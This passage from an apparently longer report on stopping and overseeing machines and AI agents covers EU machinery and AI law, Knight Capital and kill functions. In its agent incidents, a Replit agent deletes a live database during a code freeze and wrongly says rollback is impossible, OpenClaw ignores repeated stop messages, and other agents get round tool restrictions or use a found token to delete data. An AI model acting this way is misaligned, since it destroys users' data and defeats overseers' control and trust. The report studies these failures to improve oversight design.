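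If the arm were moving at half the speed and braked equally hard, it would take half as long to stop after reacting. The worker would cover 36 centimeters and the arm about eight, so 59 centimeters would be enough. Slowing down early therefore lets the robot keep working at a distance where it would otherwise have to stop. A real design also has to account for other factors, such as errors in measuring the worker's position.

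Hand guiding lets a worker lead the robot's arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring is supposed to prevent contact with a moving robot, while power and force limiting allows contact but is supposed to keep it from being hard enough to injure people. The choice of method depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent.

### A backup for other safeguards

None of these methods relies on someone noticing the danger and pressing a button in time. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, emergency stops must back up other safeguards and never replace them. Motor Control Warehouse uses the engineers' term for such a backup, "complementary protective measure".

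The robot cell shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose the company replaces the light curtain with a colleague standing beside the emergency stop. She needs one second to notice someone walking toward the arm and press the button, and the system needs another 0.35 seconds to stop. In that time, the person walks more than two meters. If she spends the first ten seconds of the person's approach reading a message, the distance grows to about 18 meters.

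Two other requirements support the same conclusion. Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations, and designers must limit the need for operators to intervene. A colleague who looks away for ten seconds is making an easily foreseeable error. After an accident, a designer can't justify leaving out a guard by saying that somebody could have pressed the emergency stop.

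The colleague may still share the blame. If she sees someone walk into the arm's path, has five seconds to press a button within reach and decides not to, she is counterfactually responsible for the injury because she could have prevented it. So is the designer, who could have fitted a guard that kept people out. But the designer also had a duty to plan for the colleague's mistakes, whereas she had no duty to make up for a missing guard.

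Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue more broadly in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that when new technology creates new risks at work, the people who design, make and deploy it should be accountable, not workers. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, they imagine a forklift with an AI system that is supposed to detect people and brake. The system fails to recognize a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. There is no record of why the system failed.

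Their principle fits the machinery rules well, but it is too broad if it also excuses a driver who was texting. It is harder to judge a driver who was paying attention but braked half a second too late. If his employer had taught him to expect automatic braking, the employer would be partly responsible for his slower reaction, even though an investigator might conclude that he had a working brake pedal and could have used it. The record that Ståhl and Romani want would help an investigator tell these cases apart.

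### The Machinery Regulation and remote supervisors

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It doesn't cover weapons such as a Patriot battery, and a program that only deletes records isn't machinery. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that the European Commission planned to publish a guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026 and had released draft chapters dated October 18.

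In July 2026, the European Union moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, which has its own rule about stop buttons. It ordered the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. The existing rules on stopping did not change.

Ståhl and Romani fear that the transfer will weaken the safeguards and leave workers facing uncertainty until 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganizing manufacturers' obligations without eliminating them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The worry about weaker safeguards seems stronger than the worry about the delay, because under the same July amendments, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products also don't apply until August 2, 2028.

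A more immediate change concerns autonomous mobile machines, which can travel and work without constant attention from an operator. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry, gives the example of a farm robot that sends alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it and start it again. Where such a machine has a remote supervisor, the regulation sets these conditions:

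- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position.
- The machine must alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to intervene.
- She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is switched off.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, so people's safety can't depend on her. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out her orders. The machine must also work inside a guarded zone, detect people and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk requires it. The general rules on stopping don't apply to the machine's travel, because the regulation has separate requirements for slowing down, braking and remaining stationary.

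Machines that a driver steers by remote control must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. An autonomous machine may keep working without input from its supervisor, but this less strict rule is reasonable only because the machine's own sensors are supposed to protect anyone in its path.

The text allows the supervisor's remote controls to work only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for starting a machine, but it also applies to stopping one. Read literally, it could mean that a broken camera disables her remote stop when she most needs it. A designer can reduce this danger by making the machine stop itself if the camera fails.

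These provisions cover what the supervisor may do and what she can see, but they don't guarantee her a minimum time to respond or limit how many machines she may watch. The operator with twelve warehouse robots could have an accurate display for each one and still be dealing with an alert from the third when the ninth traps someone's foot. Her employer can find out how many robots she can handle by timing her responses when several alerts arrive at once.

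## Stopping and undoing the actions of software

Unlike a motor, which stops working soon after it loses power, a program can start work that continues after the program itself has stopped. If an AI agent sends an e-mail, starts a deletion on a rented server and crashes a second later, the e-mail has still been sent and the deletion continues.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) compares the places where someone can interrupt an agent. It explains that if the provider of the AI model stops answering requests, the program around the model keeps running, along with any commands it has already issued. If the company using the agent cuts off one of its tools, the program may try again or take another route. Stopping the agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already changed elsewhere.

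Common technical standards don't guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. *Airlock* (2026) reports that under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a standard for communication between agents, requires an attempt to cancel, which may fail.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 employees and someone stops it during the 401st payment. The last 599 employees go unpaid, and the 401st may or may not have her money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message from a remote system doesn't prove that a request had no effect. If the agent later restarts from the top of the list, it pays the first 400 employees twice. A better stop would let the agent finish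 and record the payment in progress, but start no others.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

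Knight had written new router code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg, which sent out smaller orders without end.

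From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second.

From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't linked to the router, so it couldn't stop new orders automatically.

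Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected the router at any time. But the company had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

The technicians made things worse when they tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The older version was the dangerous one, though undoing the latest change is a natural response to a fault that appears after an update.

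The technicians could probably have stopped the losses, but they didn't know which action would do it. Disconnecting after five minutes would still have left a loss of about $51 million, assuming the loss grew evenly at about $10 million a minute. The SEC brought its case against the firm, which agreed to pay $12 million, and described it as the first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

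### What market rules require of a kill function

The US rule that Knight broke relies mainly on automatic limits, which don't depend on anyone reading an e-mail. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds.

Article 12 of a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, headed *Kill functionality*, also requires investment firms to have a manual way to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm doesn't need a single button and can combine switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all the orders or any subset of them.

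Trading venues need their own kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as reproduced in the handbook of the FCA, the UK regulator, lists when they use it. One case is when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, so the venue can still cancel orders for a firm whose system is broken.

These powers cover only unexecuted orders, so they can't reverse a trade. Cancelling pending orders doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new ones, so Knight would have needed to disconnect its router as well.

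The trading software company CQG built its *Emergency Controls* page to meet the EU requirement. A user can cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, but must confirm the action first. An emergency stop button on a machine works without confirmation. The extra step seems defensible where cancelling the wrong orders could be costly, but a test of the stop should include the time needed to confirm.

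### Two agents that kept going

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, which protects the data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

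The second case, from February 2026, involved OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a user's e-mail. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation, and her instruction to wait disappeared.

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing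 a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it didn't stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete them. Either way, Yue could abort the agent's actions at the computer, but the chat window on her phone only appeared to give her that option. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation.

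Soon afterwards, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. This is an improvement, but a person in a hurry shouldn't have to remember the right wording, and the software still accepts only messages that consist entirely of a stop phrase. The listed examples don't include "Stop don't do anything".

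Even if a stop button works perfectly, an operator may press it too late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case from 2026 in which an agent deleted about 470 files a second. At that rate, an operator who took 15 seconds to press "stop" would have lost about 7,000 files.

### What 290 reports of damaged files show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study in which user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports, also describes failures like these. In 38 reports, agents ignored the user's instructions, and in 28 they lost the instructions when the software condensed a long session. In 77, they could get around restrictions on their file tools by running an ordinary command.

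In the study's cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68 percent of the time, so an operator can't count on it to report the problem. Where it was known whether the data was recovered, 40 percent of cases involved permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often agents cause lasting damage.

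The study proposes a file system called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the disk and has three main features:

- **Staging.** The agent sees its own changes, but the original files stay as they were until the user commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself.
- **Snapshots.** After each command, the system saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed, so that the agent can go back if something looks wrong.
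- **Permission for sensitive access.** The user decides whether the agent may read something like a private key. If she doesn't answer in time, the system refuses.

The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. In one, a program meant to tidy code also deleted documentation. The agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. It accepted the damage in the other three, for example when a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The real files remained intact in those three because nobody had committed the changes.

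On 112 routine tasks, the same agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and it asked the user fewer questions (0.4 per task instead of 0.9). The results are promising, but the projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, and no human reviewers took part. A tired user might well commit all three changes that the agent missed.

### Moving the point of no return

Software can stage a deletion, which means preparing it without carrying it out. An operator can then still prevent the deletion until the software commits it, which may be hours later.

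The hosting company Railway made such a change after an agent in April 2026 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. The 48-hour delay now covers deletions through that interface too, according to Railway in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full.

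For the storage company whose agent deletes a database over 40 seconds, the options look like this:

| Arrangement | What the sales team notices at first | Last chance to save every record |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | Records disappear | Before the deletion starts |
| Staged deletion | Nothing | When the operator commits it |
| Deletion with a 48-hour delay | The whole database disappears from view | 48 hours after the command |
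| Immediate deletion after a full backup | Records disappear | When the backup expires, if it works |

The 48-hour delay gives the operator the 50 seconds she needs to ask the sales team. She may not need to ask, because salespeople who can't open their customer list will probably call her. Staging wouldn't prompt that call, because nothing changes for the salespeople until she commits. But a database that people use once a quarter could be inaccessible for two days without anyone noticing, so the delay should depend on how often people need the data.

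Some actions can be undone only if the software prepares for the reversal before they run. *CoAgent* (2026) builds each tool in three parts: one saves whatever a reversal would need, one performs the action and one reverses it. For a database deletion, the first part copies the tables and their contents. Without that copy, a reversal written after the deletion would have no data to restore.

The system in *Cordon* (2026) holds back messages and other external effects until the whole task passes a check. If someone aborts the task before then, the system discards the local changes and never releases the messages. After release, people can only try to repair the consequences.

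These features are still uncommon in research on agents that run for long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

Restoring an old state can also cause harm. For example, restoring Monday's database on Wednesday may erase Tuesday's orders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing actions is especially difficult when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

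### How to test a software stop

A test should measure what happens outside the program, since the screen may say "stopped" while work continues elsewhere. The storage company could proceed as follows:

1. Make a copy of the system with dummy data, a test mail server and a test payment account. Record every change and message where it arrives.
2. Start a long task and run it once without interruption, to check that it would otherwise continue.
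3. Repeat the task and trigger the stop partway through, using the device the operator would really have. If she carries a phone, the test should use the phone.
4. Measure the time from her command to the last external effect.
5. List everything that continues: other agents, background processes, queued messages, scheduled jobs and automatic retries.
6. Restore the original state, compare it with a saved copy and record how long this takes and what is missing.

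One test might produce this record:

| Time after the operator presses "stop" | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The screen shows "stopped" |
| 9 seconds | A deletion already running on another server finishes |
| 60 seconds | An automatic retry deletes a second database |
| 5 minutes | A queued e-mail tells customers that their accounts are closed |

The stopping time is 60 seconds for deletions and five minutes for e-mails, but an assessor who timed only the screen would have recorded two seconds.

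The timing of a stop matters because different parts of a program may handle it differently. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a specification for the software that runs agents, recommends stopping at each phase, including while a tool is running, while an approval request is open and while the program is waiting to retry. One fault it lists is treating a stop during a retry wait as an ordinary failure. After a stop, no new tool or model request should start, and any open approval requests should disappear so nobody can accidentally approve an action from a cancelled task.

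The same specification recommends 30 repetitions of the phases where a stop and another event are most likely to collide. That many runs would reveal frequent faults but not rare ones. A stop that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 independent trials about 4 percent of the time.

A useful measure for stops that rely on the agent's compliance is the number of commands the agent issues after being told to halt. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) used this measure in an experiment in which agents were told to halt after their first or second command. It recorded separately whether the agent mentioned the halt, because an agent can acknowledge an instruction to stop and keep working.

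The company should repeat the test for every way the agent can act. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham asked Railway to restore a live project and learned that the 48-hour window didn't apply to deletions from the command line. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had deleted data from inside a database. Railway's staff replied that this was very different from the PocketOS case, in which the agent had deleted the underlying storage.

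### What nobody can take back

An agent's own memory is data, so its operator can always return it to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts this with the outside world, where actions can only sometimes be reversed. A company can replace a leaked password, for example, but it can't undo whatever someone has already done with the old one.

*CoAgent* classes external e-mails and payments as actions with no reversal "at any cost". A refund is a second payment, which may arrive late or not at all, and the first may already have made someone miss their rent. *Task-State Governance* (2026) puts refunds in a separate category called compensation, along with cancellation notices sent after mistaken messages. It also recommends that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

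For actions that the operator may be unable to undo, she needs an approval right or a delay before anything leaves the system. If payments wait in a queue until 5:00 p.m., she can cancel one before then. Afterward, getting the money back may depend on the recipient's willingness to return it.

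## Meeting the GDPR and the EU AI Act

Two EU laws contain the main rules on human oversight of automated decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to the person a decision affects. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies that build and use "high-risk" AI systems. Neither law uses the terms approval, veto and abort as this reference does, so a designer has to work out what each duty requires, who benefits from it, and when.

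The storage agent that deletes unused databases probably falls outside the main oversight rules of both laws, because deleting a database isn't normally a decision about a particular person and isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But a lender whose software scores loan applicants has to consider both.

### A right to a human after the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are three exceptions:

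- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that relies on the second exception must provide the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

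In practice, human intervention usually means a review after the decision. Suppose the lender's software refuses an application, the applicant complains, and an employee grants the loan a week later. The employee has used a power of reversal, but if the applicant lost the apartment she wanted to buy in the meantime, the new decision doesn't get it back.

This right also belongs to the applicant, not to the employee who reviews her case. If the applicant doesn't know about the right or is too discouraged to use it, Article 22 doesn't require anyone to look at her application again.

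The lender could instead have an employee decide each case before the applicant hears anything. That would give the employee an approval right, and the decision might no longer be "solely" automated. But this works only if the employee really makes the decision.

### What makes a reviewer more than a formality

In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explained how to distinguish real from token human involvement. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who reviews a complaint must also consider anything the applicant adds.

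This test overlaps with the four conditions for preventive ability. A reviewer with authority to change the decision has a permitted move, and that move works if the system carries out the reviewer's decision. Competence and access to the data meet the knowledge condition. The guidelines don't set a minimum time, but a reviewer who gets 40 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read can't consider all the relevant data.

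An assessor can check each part separately. She can ask a reviewer to change a test decision and see whether the change reaches the applicant's account. She can also compare the reviewer's screen with the full file and time a careful reading. She can't establish any of this from a job title such as "senior credit reviewer".

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

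The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) answers that it is one if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on the score. The reasoning has three steps:

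1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Software produces the score by profiling the person, so the processing is solely automated.
3. The score affects the person significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low one leads the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain its decision but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

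The judgment describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can violate even if nobody complains. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the German law on scoring qualified as one.

### What SCHUFA means for nominal approvers

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even if people took part in the banks' decisions, because those people followed the scores in almost all cases. This is a reasonable warning to lenders, but the CJEU didn't examine what any bank employee did. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

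The result looks surprising next to the formal definitions of responsibility. Suppose a loan officer is free to grant or refuse any application:

```
SCHUFA
├─ gives a high score → Loan officer
│                       ├─ grants → loan
│                       └─ refuses → no loan
└─ gives a low score → Loan officer
                       ├─ grants → loan
                       └─ refuses → no loan
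```

If SCHUFA gives a low score and the officer refuses the loan, she is counterfactually responsible, because she could have granted it. She also saw to the refusal, because she could guarantee it throughout and her choice determined it. SCHUFA is not responsible in either sense, yet under the judgment its score is already a decision about the applicant.

These results don't contradict each other, because the tree shows what the officer could do and the CJEU looked at what lenders usually do. But if the bank's rules forbid her to lend to anyone with a low score, the "grants" branch after a low score disappears. SCHUFA then sees to the refusal by giving the low score, and the officer isn't responsible in either sense. An assessor should therefore find out whether officers have ever granted a loan despite a low score, and what happened to those officers afterward.

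The judgment doesn't set a minimum rate at which an approver has to disagree with the software, and a disagreement rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose the lender's software recommends refusing 200 applicants and the officer overrules it four times. She may be approving its recommendations without thinking, or she may have read every file carefully and found that the software was nearly always right.

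The lender could learn more by giving officers 50 test files, each in two versions that differ only in the score. Each version should go to a different officer so that nobody recognizes a file. If 48 of the applicants get a loan with the high score and a refusal with the low one, the score is effectively making the decision. If officers usually reach the same answer for both versions, they are giving real weight to other information. Some influence is legitimate, since a score can contain useful evidence, but an officer who can't say what would outweigh a low score probably isn't exercising much judgment.

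### Explaining the decision

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the company reached it. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain why the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of other scores from the six months before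 and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The CJEU instead requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

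An explanation may be suitable if it tells the person how much a change in their data would have affected the result. For example, a lender might write: "We refused your application mainly because you have lived at your address for two months. With the same income and two years at that address, you would have qualified." An applicant who has lived there for six years would know what to contest. But such an explanation doesn't show whether length of residence is a fair reason to refuse someone.

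A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects companies from having to reveal everything, but it can delay an applicant who needs an answer quickly.

The law firm Pinsent Masons interprets the case as an extension of SCHUFA and says the credit assessment was again itself a decision, not just one factor in the phone company's decision. The CJEU was ruling on the customer's rights, not the reviewer's training, but the main lesson for designers is that the employee who reviews a complaint needs at least as good an explanation as the customer gets. A reviewer who sees only "insufficient score" can't tell whether the customer's objection is a good one.

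### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several EU digital laws in two packages called omnibuses. The AI omnibus became law in 2026. The other, which would amend the GDPR, was still under negotiation in December 2026.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have settled a dispute about contracts by letting a lender argue that an automated decision was "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have made it easier to automate the first decision and leave people with only a review afterward.

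The member states negotiate through the Council of the EU. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that in a later draft, from May, the Council restored the "right not to be subject" but kept other parts of the Commission's rewrite. The point about contracts moved to recital 38, a passage in the preamble that can guide interpretation but isn't binding.

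Barczentewicz wanted a more ambitious reform and EDRi wanted to keep the existing protection, but both say the Council had restored the basic prohibition, which is fairly good evidence that it had. Barczentewicz also reports that the draft gave the EDPB the job of writing guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. A June note from the Council's presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), lists recital 38 as unchanged and doesn't include automated decisions among the main simplifications.

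The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should agree on its own position in February. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the final negotiations can't start until it does. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 applies, so a lender that designs its process around the proposed wording is taking a risk.

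### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. It also includes AI used as a safety component in the water supply, so the waterworks program that adjusts the chlorine dose may well be high-risk if it uses AI.

Under the AI Act, the *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer*, such as a bank that buys a scoring program, uses the system. The Act uses "operator" as a general term for providers, deployers and other companies in the supply chain. In this report, the word still means the person who oversees the system.

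Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

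Operators must be able to understand the AI system's relevant capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. At the waterworks, for example, the night operator should know that the program becomes unreliable after heavy rain. She also needs measurements that don't come from the program, because a faulty sensor could make its output wrong and mislead her.

A training course or an on-screen warning can remind operators of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but operators may still miss the machine's mistakes. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. Planted test cases would show whether awareness improves an operator's performance.

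The operator must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. "Dose change 14" would not meet this requirement if the operator can't tell whether 14 is a quantity, a percentage or an error code. The provider could display the old dose, the new dose and the legal maximum together. It should also test whether tired operators understand the display, because the provider's own engineers already know what the numbers mean.

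**Disregard, override or reverse the output.** An operator must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or not to follow its output. A loan officer who can overrule the score has this power, but the clause doesn't guarantee her time to use it or specify what happens if she doesn't respond. Some actions also can't be reversed, so a provider whose system acts immediately may need to add a delay.

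**Intervene or stop the system.** The operator needs a way to intervene in the system's operation or to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. At the waterworks, cutting off the chlorine pump might let untreated water through, so the safe state could be continuing at the last dose a human approved. As with the scrapyard crane, the designer has to decide what should keep working after the stop.

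The five clauses don't require an approval right for every action. A veto or abort right may be enough if it suits the risk and people can use it effectively. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum veto window or a maximum number of systems per operator. This flexibility makes sense in a law that covers both bank loans and water treatment, but it lets a provider produce an impressive list of features without showing that anyone can use them in time.

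### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two people hold this approval right jointly, so either can block the action by not confirming.

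Suppose a camera at a stadium identifies a visitor as someone the stadium has banned. Two employees must each compare the images before anyone removes him. If the second employee clicks "agree" after seeing only a message that the first has confirmed the match, she hasn't verified it separately. The preamble allows one of the two to be the person using the system. It also suggests that it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically, although two names in a log don't show that both employees compared the images.

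The two-person rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, where the software only confirms that someone is who he claims to be, as when a phone recognizes its owner. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may be sensible when a delay would be dangerous. But a false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or detention, so a police force that uses the exception should have another way to catch mistakes.

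### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the AI Act requires a bank that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Buying a system with a good override button is therefore not enough. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

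"Support" is a useful addition to the GDPR regulators' test. A loan officer may have formal authority to overrule the score but no time to call the applicant, no access to the bank's lawyers and a manager who complains about every exception. To judge whether the bank supports the officer, an assessor should look at her workload and at what happened to her after the last few times she refused to follow the score.

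The provider's and deployer's duties also depend on each other. Training the bank's officers won't help if the vendor's software doesn't let anyone change or disregard a score. Even when the software has the right controls, the vendor can't design a screen that makes up for the bank assigning one officer to 200 cases a day. The contract should state how many cases the vendor assumed each officer would handle, and the bank should test that assumption with its own staff.

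A human decision under the AI Act can also take a case out of Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, but only if the human's role is more than nominal. After SCHUFA, a bank also has to check whether a score it buys from another company already counted as a decision before the bank's own officer opened the file.

### When the duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses, such as credit scoring, from August 2, 2026. The Council adopted the AI omnibus on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Barczentewicz explains that the omnibus postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Machinery now follows a separate route through the Machinery Regulation.

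The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so a lender that scores applicants automatically can't wait until December 2027 to provide human review. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A bank that buys a scoring program in 2027 should therefore ask whether the vendor plans to meet Article 14 anyway. Systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline.

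More detailed guidance is supposed to come from two documents. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying its high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU officially recognizes such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Neither document can specify how quickly a particular waterworks' night operator reacts, so a designer can start measuring that now.

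The main duties look like this:

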